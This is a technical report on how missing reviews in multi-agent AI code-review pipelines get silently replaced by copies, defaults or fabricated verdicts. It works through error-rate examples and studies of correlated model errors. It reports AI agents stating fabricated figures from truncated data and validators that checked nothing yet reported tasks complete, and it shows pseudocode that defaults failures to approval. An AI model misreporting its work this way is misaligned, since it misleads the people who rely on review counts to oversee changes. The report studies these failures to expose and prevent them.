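# Silent substitution of missing reviews in multi-agent AI pipelines

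## Review by several agents, and how a review goes missing

In multi-agent review, several AI agents check a piece of work before anyone accepts it. An agent here is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by reading files or running commands. Software teams have adopted the practice because coding agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in its March 2026 announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year. It also reported that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once a team of reviewing agents ran on nearly every change.

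Silent substitution is one way this kind of check can fail. A reviewer crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing, another program or model supplies the missing review, and the final report still lists a full set. Someone who reads that three of three reviewers responded cannot tell that one of them never did.

### An ordinary pipeline

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop a web application from logging its users out too early. The agent edits two files and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the shared code. An orchestrator then assigns three reviewers to the change. The orchestrator is the agent or program that assigns work to other agents, collects their outputs and reports the result. Each reviewer is an agent whose job is to judge the change and return a verdict. It sees the original request, the diff (the lines added and removed) and its instructions,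 but not what the other reviewers write. The harness is the ordinary software that starts the agents, passes their messages and records events. A decision rule turns the verdicts into one decision. In this example, the rule is to merge the change if at least two of the three reviewers approve it and to hold it otherwise.

Published designs vary the outline. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, print the full prompts for their version of MARS, a review system from 2025. Three reviewers work in parallel, and each returns four labelled fields: a decision to accept or reject, a confidence from 1 to 5, a justification and, on a rejection, a list of errors. A meta-reviewer then reads the three reviews and decides. It must not count votes, and should prefer whichever position has concrete evidence behind it. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*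 (2026) describes an orchestrator that consults more expensive reviewers only while a pull request remains undecided, and rejects it if it is still undecided after the last one.

The MARS protocol has no step for a reviewer that fails to return a review. The orchestrator is told to start the meta-reviewer once all three reviews are in, and the meta-reviewer's prompt has a labelled slot for each. The protocol lists six common mistakes, such as letting reviewers see each other's output, but a missing review is not among them. If the second reviewer fails, the orchestrator has to either put something else in the second slot or depart from its instructions. In one of their set-ups, Qiu and Gill gave the protocol as plain text to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which acted as both orchestrator and author: it wrote the fix, started its own reviewers and collected their answers.

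How much a missing review matters depends on what follows the decision rule. Anthropic leaves approval to a person, who may notice that a review looks thin. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes to drop that step and let a structured sign-off from agents authorize the merge, so no person would check the count first.

### The ways a review goes missing

A review is missing if it was commissioned but its verdict is not available when the decision rule runs, whatever the cause. Research agents give some idea of how often subagents (agents that another agent starts for a subtask) fail to deliver. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes an orchestrator that handed out 9,016 web-research tasks while answering 1,266 questions. 7.0% of the tasks ended in an error, 5.5% were still running when the orchestrator gave its final answer, and 0.4% were never picked up by any agent. These rates are at best a rough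 guide to how often reviews go missing, because long searches on the live web probably fail more often than reviews of a small diff.

The causes carry over better. About 91% of the errors arose in the provider's infrastructure, more than half of them from a single gateway that could not authenticate its requests. The losses were also clustered. With about seven tasks per question, independent losses at these rates would have affected well over half of the questions, but the actual losses affected 36.3%. Reviewers in one pipeline share dependencies of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so reaching one limit can stop all three reviewers at once.

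Some reviews are lost to a crash, a timeout or a rate limit (a cap on requests, which a server enforces with error code 429), and these leave an error that the harness can record. The handling varies, even between versions of one harness. When a server error interrupts an answer, Claude Code now keeps the finished part and continues from it. Anthropic notes that versions before 2.1.199 discarded the partial output and reported the whole turn as an error. The old behaviour wasted work, but the error was hard to mistake for a complete answer.

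Some missing reviews look like successful ones. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers, explains that when a safety classifier makes Claude decline a request, the refusal arrives as a normal HTTP 200 response, the code for success. The reason is in a separate field, so a harness that checks only the code will file the refusal as a review. An empty answer can arrive the same way, with two or three tokens, no content and a marker for natural completion. The guide's sample handler passes on an empty string in that case. A pipeline that merges unless a reviewer lists errors would then treat the empty string as a clean review.

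*MAESTRO* (2026), which introduces a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite frequently returned empty or null output when it was uncertain. An empty review produced this way would be closer to "I can't judge this" than to approval.

Malformed answers are complete but do not fit the required format, as when a reviewer writes "accept with reservations" where the harness allows only "accept" or "reject". Truncated answers stop early because the model has reached its output limit or filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Truncation is more dangerous than it looks because agents may treat partial data as complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran agents on 30 tasks and deliberately made a tool fail. When the tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong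 answer stated as fact. When the operating system denied access outright, 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in an honest failure. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 after receiving half of the rows, when the true total was 48,750.

The experiment used data files, not reviews, and two of its four models, from the Llama 3.1 family, were old by the time of the study. But DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, still fabricated data in 27.2% of the truncated-data runs. An orchestrator that receives half a review is in much the same position as those agents, because the text it has is genuine and reads sensibly, and may give no sign that the objections were in the second half.

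### Finished reviews that never arrive

A review can also go missing after the reviewer has completed it correctly. In mid-2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, complained in *Reports Not Reaching the Main Agent* on the company's forum that subagents' reports kept failing to arrive. Staff had reproduced the problem. When a subagent writes its detailed findings and then adds a short closing message, the main agent sometimes receives only the closing message. For example, a reviewer could list three serious bugs and end with "full report above", and the main agent might receive only that last line. The main agent then tends to run the subagent again to get the detail, even though the user can open the full report in the subagent's result card.

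Subagents return little to the orchestrator partly by design. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that a subagent is valuable for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, since every token there competes for the model's attention. Claude Code follows the same principle. According to Anthropic, a subagent's intermediate work stays inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent. Cursor staff advised users to have subagents put their complete findings in the final message.

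Two other Cursor reports concern reviewers. In *Subagent (Bugbot) completes but result returns "connection was interrupted"*, a user showed that the built-in code reviewer finished within seconds on a small diff and wrote its full answer to disk, but the parent agent received a connection error. Staff confirmed that the return channel had failed, that no timeout was involved, and that restarting the review would hit the same fault. In *I think Cursor is having issues seeing results from Subagent reviews*, the main agent kept waiting for two reviewers that had already finished, and the user, tee-em, pasted their reports in by hand.

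Claude Code's team mode can produce a similar gap without any bug. A team member's final message reaches nobody unless the agent explicitly sends it, according to *Your Claude Code Subagent Said It Was Done. It Wasn't*, by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for the tool. The lead agent gets a notice that the member has gone idle and can mistake it for a sign that the work is complete.

Even when an answer reaches the orchestrator, it may not be used. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 1,430 execution records that had failures in using tools or evidence. In 300 of them, a relevant result was available, but the agents ignored it, left it out of their debate or did not share it with those who needed it.

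### Slow or dead

If the second reviewer has been silent for nine minutes, it may have crashed in the first second, or it may still be working through a long file or queuing at a busy server. It may also have finished, with its answer stuck on the way back. In every case, the orchestrator observes only that no message has come.

This is an old problem in distributed computing. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) considered processes that must agree on a yes-or-no value when there is no upper limit on how long a step or a message may take. They proved that every protocol for this task can run forever, even if only one process may fail. The theorem does not stop a review pipeline from reaching a decision, because one orchestrator can decide alone. But the difficulty behind the proof still applies, because silence is not evidence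 of a crash when there is no limit on delay. Asking the reviewer whether it is still running helps only if it replies, since a missing reply could also mean either a crash or a delay.

Programmers set a timeout, the longest time a program will wait. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and then setting the limit at the response time that 99.9% of requests meet. With three reviewers and that limit, the program would wrongly give up on at least one review in about 0.3% of changes. With a tighter limit that 95% of reviews meet, this would happen in about 14% of changes, even if every reviewer were working. Both figures assume that the delays are independent.

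The method works best when response times are predictable, but review times are not. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its commercial service, gives an average of 20 minutes, with cost growing with the size and complexity of the change. A fixed time limit will therefore tend to cut off reviews of large and complicated changes, where a missing review is likely to do the most harm. The *ArcticSwarm* results show a similar pattern. The system answered 52.2% of questions correctly when a task was still running, against 81.6% when no task had failed or was unfinished, and the questions with unfinished tasks were harder.

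A timeout limits how long the orchestrator waits for a review. When it expires, the reviewer may not have failed and may still be working, so its verdict could arrive after the merge. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run tasks in parallel, the run ends at the main agent's first call to finish. The harness logs any results it has not yet presented to the agent, but they do not delay the end of the run. A pipeline built that way could merge a change even though its log contains a rejection that the main agent never saw.

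### What counts as silent substitution

Silent substitution has taken place when three conditions hold together:

1. A commissioned verdict is missing.
2. Content from another source takes its place in the decision.
3. The record presents that content as the commissioned reviewer's verdict.

When a run of Anthropic's review service fails, the check on the pull request ends with the title "Code review timed out", or a similar title for errors. It posts no findings and does not block the merge. An unreviewed change may well go through, but anyone who looks at the check can see that the review did not happen.

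**A retry of the same reviewer** is not a substitution if the model, instructions and material are all the same. The second attempt may reach a different verdict, but it is still the commissioned reviewer's own. A retry on a different model, which Anthropic's programming guide recommends after most refusals, is a sensible way to get an answer. In a review pipeline, however, it meets the second condition, and whether it is silent depends on which model the record names.

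**A repaired JSON answer.** JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange labelled fields, and models sometimes get its punctuation wrong. A program that adds a missing bracket doesn't change the verdict, so there is no substitution. If the decision field is missing and the program writes "accept" into it, the verdict has come from the program. In an intermediate case, a second model reads the reviewer's justification and infers a decision. The second model is only copying if the justification plainly states a decision; otherwise it is judging the change, and the record should name that model. A MARS review opens with the decision, so a truncated one can keep its "reject" and lose the list of errors.

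A reviewer can return a verdict without having read the whole file, or any of it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with four review agents whose file-reading tools returned at most 500 lines per call. A reviewer that made one such call on a 2,000-line file and then approved it would have seen a quarter of the text. Claude Fast describes a worse case, in which a validator was denied permission, validated nothing and reported the task as complete. This report classes such verdicts as bad reviews, not substituted ones, because it defines substitution by where the verdict came from, which can be checked in a log. Classing them as missing would require someone to decide how much reading is enough. A bad review can do just as much harm as a substituted one, and the remedy is to check which files the reviewer opened.

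**A disclosed self-review.** Here the orchestrator, or the agent that wrote the change, fills the gap with its own assessment and says so. The first two conditions hold and the third fails. Such a review deserves little weight because, as teaching slides from UT Austin explain, the model's earlier choices are still in its context and agreeing with them is the easy continuation. Qiu and Gill's results partly support this. When a model critiqued and revised its own code, its pass rate on 105 programming tasks was 77%, the same as with no review, but adding one separate reviewer left it at 77% too. The disclosure also has to reach whoever relies on the count. If the self-review is disclosed only in the log and the pull request summary reads "three of three approved", the third condition holds for everyone who sees only the summary.

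A pipeline that avoids silent substitution still needs a policy for missing reviews, and this report compares three. Under tabling, the pipeline postpones the decision until the missing review arrives or someone with authority rules on the case. Under abstention, it records the review as missing and decides from the verdicts that did arrive. Under declared substitution, it uses a stand-in reviewer chosen by a rule fixed in advance and names that reviewer in the record. A self-review that an agent improvises after the failure does not count as declared substitution, even if the agent openly discloses it.

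## Why a filled-in review is not a second opinion

A second and a third review are useful because they may catch what the first one missed, but only if the reviewers miss different things. A substituted verdict fills the empty slot but may add nothing to the check, because it may repeat a judgment that the decision rule has already counted or come from a program that never examined the change. The effect on the check depends on how independent the original reviewers were.

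### Separate reviewers and independent errors

Two reviewers' errors are statistically independent if the chance that one misses a bad change is the same whether or not the other misses it. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their individual chances. If each misses one bad change in five, both miss one in 25.

Independence is a property of the reviewers' errors over many changes, and no setting in the harness guarantees it. The harness can give each reviewer its own context window, and the developer can write different instructions for each one or run them on different models. Each of these steps removes one reason for reviewers to make the same mistakes but leaves others in place. Suppose a change to the login code keeps users logged in for longer, as the developer asked, but also keeps old sessions alive after a password reset. If the code for password resets is in a file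 outside the diff, three reviewers who see only the diff will probably all approve, even with separate contexts, because none of them has that file.

Frequent agreement does not prove dependence either, since accurate reviewers agree mostly because they are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) points out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The cases that help detect dependence are those where at least one reviewer is wrong.

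### Three reviewers and one missing verdict

Suppose that each of three reviewers approves a bad change with probability 0.2 and rejects a good one with probability 0.1, and that a merge again needs two approvals. If errors are independent, all three reviewers approve a bad change with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and exactly two approve it with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096. A bad change therefore passes with probability 0.104, about half the rate for a single reviewer. The panel blocks a good change with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

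Now the third reviewer crashes, and the orchestrator fills the slot with a copy of the first reviewer's verdict. If the first reviewer approves, the change has its two approvals whatever the second reviewer says. If the first reviewer rejects, the change can get at most one approval. The first reviewer alone decides, however good the second review is, so the error rates go back to 0.2 and 0.1.

The filler may instead be a blanket approval, for example when a harness treats an empty answer as "no problems found". A change then needs only one real approval, so a bad change passes with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The pipeline blocks a good change only when both remaining reviewers reject it, which has probability 0.01. Developers tend to notice good changes that get stuck, so the broken pipeline can look better than a working one because it blocks fewer of them.

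Both cases fit a more general formula. The two real reviewers both approve a bad change with probability 0.04, and they split with probability 0.32, in which case the filler decides. If the filler ignores the real verdicts and approves bad changes with probability *s*, a bad change passes with probability 0.04 + 0.32*s*. A fair coin has *s* = 0.5, so bad changes pass with probability 0.2, and good changes are blocked with probability 0.1. Copying another reviewer's verdict gives exactly the same error rates. A fresh review by a stand-in with the original error rates brings the probability of passing a bad change back to 0.104, provided that the stand-in's errors are independent too.

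If a copy replaces the third verdict in one in twenty decisions, the average pass rate for bad changes rises only from 0.104 to 0.109. This average is misleading if a fixed time limit mostly cuts off reviews of large changes, because those changes then get the weaker check.

The rates of 0.2 and 0.1 are illustrative, and current reviewers can do far worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test in which ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Seven lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong ones, while three strict models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. A majority vote is better than one reviewer only if each reviewer is wrong less than half the time, so with reviewers as lenient as those seven, a third independent vote lets more bad changes through. If each reviewer independently approves 80% of bad changes,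 the full panel passes 89.6% of them, while a panel with a copied verdict passes 80%.

### When reviewers share a cause of error

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several reviewers err on the same case, as the missing password-reset file did above. Engineers who design redundant safety equipment estimate the effect of such failures with the beta-factor method. It attributes a fraction, beta, of each component's failures to a shared cause that defeats every component at once, and treats the rest as independent.

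If beta is 0.5 in the example, half of each reviewer's misses are shared, so the shared cause makes all three reviewers miss 0.1 of bad changes. On the other 0.9, each reviewer misses with probability (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.111, which keeps the individual miss rate at 0.2. The probability that at least two of the three miss one of those changes is 0.034. The full panel therefore passes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.034 = 0.131 of bad changes. The same steps work for the other fillers and for a beta of 1.

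| Source of the third verdict | No misses shared | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commissioned reviewer | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.200 |
| A copy of the first reviewer's verdict | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| A blanket approval | 0.360 | 0.289 | 0.200 |

*Probability that a bad change passes, with two approvals needed.*

Silent substitution does the most damage to the best-designed panels, whose reviewers make independent errors. A copied verdict lets through about 10 more bad changes in every 100 when errors are independent, about 7 more when half the misses are shared, and none when all of them are. In the last case, the full panel already caught no more than one reviewer would, so a summary that read "three of three approved" overstated the check even before anything crashed.

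### A vote over three readings of the same page

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) applies the beta-factor method to a pipeline that looks up a chemical and returns its official hazard statements. The pipeline's last agent reads images of the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists the hazard codes it finds. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B each did this job, and a voter kept each code that a majority of them reported. Each model read saved pages for nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 calls across the three models. An answer counted as correct only if its set of codes matched the agency's record exactly.

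No model erred on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with more than one, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote masked 36 of these 37 failures. It protected well against the weakest model, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have produced no failures.

The only failure that reached the output began with a missing answer. Three Gemini calls failed with server errors on all three attempts. The voter then counted only the valid answers, so the two remaining models had to agree for a code to be kept. Qwen left out a code on all ten of its acetone runs, and the other two models outvoted it on nine of them. On the tenth, Gemini's call was lost, GPT-5-mini and Qwen disagreed, and the voter dropped the code. If the harness had silently filled the gap with a copy of another model's answer, the output would have been right with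 GPT-5-mini's and wrong with Qwen's, and in both cases the record would have shown three readings when only two models had answered.

Tunctürk and colleagues also allow for a faulty voter. If the voter fails with probability *v*, and at least two models fail together with probability *F*, the system fails with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*F*. Adding more models cannot reduce this probability below *v*. In a review pipeline, the orchestrator, its decision rule, and any code that fills empty slots are in the voter's position.

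The team then varied the voter's failure rate and the share of failures with a common cause. The ranges below are estimates of how often the whole system fails. They are wide because they cover many starting assumptions about the models.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Voter never fails | Voter fails 5% of the time | Voter fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5–6.1% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
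| 0.5 | 3.5–6.5% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 1 | 3.5–7.1% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

The corresponding range for Gemini alone, the middle model, is 8.2–12.6%. A voter that fails 5% of the time therefore removes most of the benefit of having three models. Common causes seem to matter much less, largely because the method takes the shared part as a fraction of the failures of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever failed. With three equally good reviewers, as in the worked example, common causes nearly double the panel's miss rate under the same method.

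The sample is too small to show whether the models' errors were independent. Ten readings of one page are not ten separate tests, so the team puts the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. If the errors were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With only seven substances, the two models would fail on different ones by chance more than half the time. When the results are counted by substance, the estimates for the vote and for GPT-5-mini alone overlap.

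### Independently written programs

People doubted that errors would be independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

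In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests.

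But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the formula for independent failures gives about 126. The excess was about 100 standard deviations. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at an end point is zero, not only if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this to the students' grasp of geometry and found no fault in the specification.

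Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than its reputation. They studied one problem and concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Some proponents of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric shortcut, in which the program computes the circle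 through three points when the task calls for the smallest circle that contains them. Many pairs of programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. The improvement came mostly from limiting the effect of the worst programs. One had failed 10,469 times by itself, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. At least 5% of the groups failed 419 times, though, which is nearly as often as the single programs at the same point in the ranking. A majority vote of three removes errors that only one program makes, but not errors that two programs share. Reviewers who all read the same request and diff are in a similar position to programmers who all read the same specification.

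### How often language models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Errors also matched more the more accurate the two models were, even if they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy.

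These findings apply only partly to reviewing. Kim and colleagues check whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Reviewers that can only approve or reject always match when both are wrong, so the relevant measure for a panel is how often they are wrong together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation between their errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. By a standard formula, *k* voters with an average error correlation of *r* amount to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) effective votes, which is 2.18 for this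 panel. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

By the same formula, at a correlation of 0.39, three real reviewers are worth 1.68 votes and two are worth 1.44. Two reviewers plus a copy of one's verdict are worth 1.37, less than the two alone, because the copy gives one reviewer double weight.

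Larger panels do not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 judges on similar tasks supplied only about two effective votes. The deficit was smaller in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten open models that compared pairs of answers had an average correlation of 0.21 and supplied 3.5 effective votes.

The closest match to reviewing comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which describes a test of six AI systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors. The correlation between two systems' detections, which is also the correlation between their misses, ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The worked example assumes that half of all misses are shared, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, toward the upper end of this range. If the beta-factor model holds, the full panel would pass between 11.3% and 14.0% of bad changes across the measured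 range. A panel with a copied verdict would pass 20%, or 6 to 9 more of every 100 bad changes.

That estimate can be wrong because correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2% of questions, more than twice the 2.1–2.3% that pairwise correlations predicted, although this result rests on only 17 questions. For three reviewers with a miss rate of 0.2 and a pairwise correlation of 0.44, the beta-factor method gives 0.131, but other patterns of shared error consistent with those two numbers give values from 0.111 to 0.289. To find the true figure, a team has to run its own panel on changes with known faults.

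### New contexts, new prompts and new models

A fresh context window alone seems to do little to make reviewers err differently. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and measured how much reviewers' findings overlapped. Two reviews by the same model under the same conditions shared 52–62% of their findings. The overlap was 60% when the same model reviewed once in the original conversation and once in a new one, and 37–46% when the second reviewer was a different model. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, though, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

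Song's records also contain examples of filled-in reviews. Fourteen calls to the other models had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the scoring had counted them as reviews with no findings. Song removed them because "a failed call is not a review". The smallest model gained 0.9 points from not seeing the requirements when the failed calls were counted as empty reviews, and 3.0 points when they were excluded. Song also dropped a whole run of same-model reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that a reviewer had produced them. The other same-model records have no raw output either, which makes the comparison between old and new contexts less certain than it appears from the figures.

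Different instructions do not reliably separate reviewers either. *MARS* (2025) reports that telling reviewers to be conservative or aggressive added no significant variety to their feedback, and that aggressive reviewers sometimes led the meta-reviewer to abandon correct answers. Kohli's panel stayed at about two effective votes under three different prompts. But sharing a prompt may make reviewers more alike. In the astrophysics test, a single model call and a full coding agent using the same structured prompt had a correlation of 0.48, near the top of the range.

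Changing the model does more to make reviews independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three models achieved 43% of the gain expected from independent failures, while votes among solutions from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the prompt or the programming language.

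Using a different model for the second review still does not guarantee independent errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If both have miss rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, that rate is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The researchers trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

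The formula shows why so little changed. For two reviewers who each miss 20% of bad changes, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of bad changes that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A pipeline that replaces a failed reviewer with a weaker model from another company may therefore gain some independence but still catch fewer bad changes.

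## How retry and fallback code fills the gap

A harness usually contains code that keeps the pipeline running when a call to a model fails, by repeating the call, switching to another model, repairing the answer or inserting a default value. *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud*, an essay for engineers who run AI agents, lists nine such measures in a typical system and says that teams added each one after a real incident. This code follows fixed rules, unlike an orchestrating model that writes the missing review itself, and nobody means it to hide anything, but it can still give the decision rule a verdict that no reviewer reached.

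### Where the failure disappears

In this pseudocode, a function asks a reviewer for a verdict and tries up to three times to get one that the program can read:

```
function get_review(reviewer, change):
    repeat up to 3 times:
        answer = call(reviewer, change)
        if answer is valid JSON:
            return answer
    return {"decision": "accept", "errors": []}   # the failure disappears here
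```

The last line returns an acceptance in the same format as a real one, so the rest of the program has no way to distinguish the two. The programmer may only have wanted to stop one unreliable reviewer from blocking every merge. If the function returned "missing" instead, the decision rule could still let the change through, and the record would correctly show that the review was missing.

The next example contains no default verdict. It calls a backup model if a reviewer fails, collects the errors that the reviewers list, and merges the change if there are none:

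```
all_errors = []
for reviewer in reviewers:
    answer = call_with_backup(reviewer, change)
    all_errors += answer.get("errors", [])        # the failure disappears here
if all_errors is empty:
    report(count(reviewers) + " reviewers found no problems")
    merge(change)
```

The marked line reads the list of errors from the answer and uses an empty list if that field is missing. An empty answer from the backup model therefore has the same effect as a careful review that found nothing. The report also gives the wrong number of reviewers, because it counts the ones that the program started, not the ones that answered.

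*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some language models returned valid JSON with no usable content when used to judge code comments. An empty object parses normally, so it doesn't cause the parsing error that broken JSON would.

### Repairs, defaults and averages

Many harnesses try several ways of extracting a verdict before they give up. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, publishes its procedure for finding a score from 1 to 5. The program looks for a number in a box, then in bold, then in double brackets, then after a label such as "score". If all of these fail, it takes the last standalone whole number in range. An answer counts as a parsing failure only if it contains no such number. This recovers scores in unusual formats, but it can also find a score where the judge gave none. For example, a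 review that broke off after "the change fails at step 5" would be scored 5 out of 5.

A simpler mistake affected an early run in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). A judge model had labelled 200 answers from a small model, and the program reported 190 as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect. It had counted "incorrect" as "correct" because the first word contains the second. The researchers knew that a model of that size would get some trivia questions wrong, so they made the program match whole words and test for "incorrect" first. A review harness that searches for "approve" could likewise count "disapprove" as approval, and a high approval rate would be much less suspicious than a small model with no wrong answers.

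When no verdict can be recovered, some programs insert one. In *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, a judge compares answers from two models. If its verdict is invalid twice, the program records a tie "to avoid introducing systematic bias". But these ties move win rates toward 50%. If a model wins 70% of the valid comparisons and a tenth of all comparisons become ties by default, its reported win rate is 68%. If a reviewer can only approve or reject, any default favours one side.

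A default does less harm if the record shows how often the program used it and how much the results depended on it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels unreadable judgments "unknown" and scores them as failures, and it reports that counting them as passes or leaving them out would give the same result on its data. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), one judge returned malformed JSON for 153 of 735 comparisons. The paper therefore reports a range, from excluding those cases to counting them all as the worst outcome.

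Averages can hide a missing verdict even when nothing replaces it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an evaluation of a Brazilian Portuguese model in which Claude, acting as judge, refused to score two of the six safety prompts, whatever answer it was shown. The program averaged the remaining four, and the original report did not mention the refusals. The team fixed this by printing the number of scored prompts next to each average and listing the judge's refusals separately.

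### Retrying until an answer is acceptable

A retry on the same model is not a substitution, but it can bias the verdict, depending on why the first attempt failed.

A dropped network connection is as likely to interrupt an approval as a rejection, so the second attempt has the same chance of approving the change as the first. When a harness retries because it could not use the answer, the failure may depend on what the reviewer said. For example, a rejection has to list errors, so it is longer than an approval and more likely to reach the output limit.

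Suppose that a reviewer approves a bad change with probability *p*, and that the harness can read a share *a* of its approvals and a share *b* of its rejections. If the harness retries until it can read the answer, and the attempts are independent, it ends up with an approval with probability

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When *a* and *b* are equal, as with network errors, this is *p*. But if the harness can parse every approval and only half of the rejections, a reviewer with a miss rate of 0.2 approves a third of bad changes. If the same happens to all three reviewers in the earlier example, the panel passes 25.9% of bad changes instead of 10.4%, even though the reviewers' judgment is no worse.

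The bias is largest when only an approval counts as acceptable. An agent that reruns a rejected review up to twice, in case the rejection was a fluke, gives a bad change three chances to be approved. If the attempts are independent, a reviewer with a miss rate of 0.2 will approve it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

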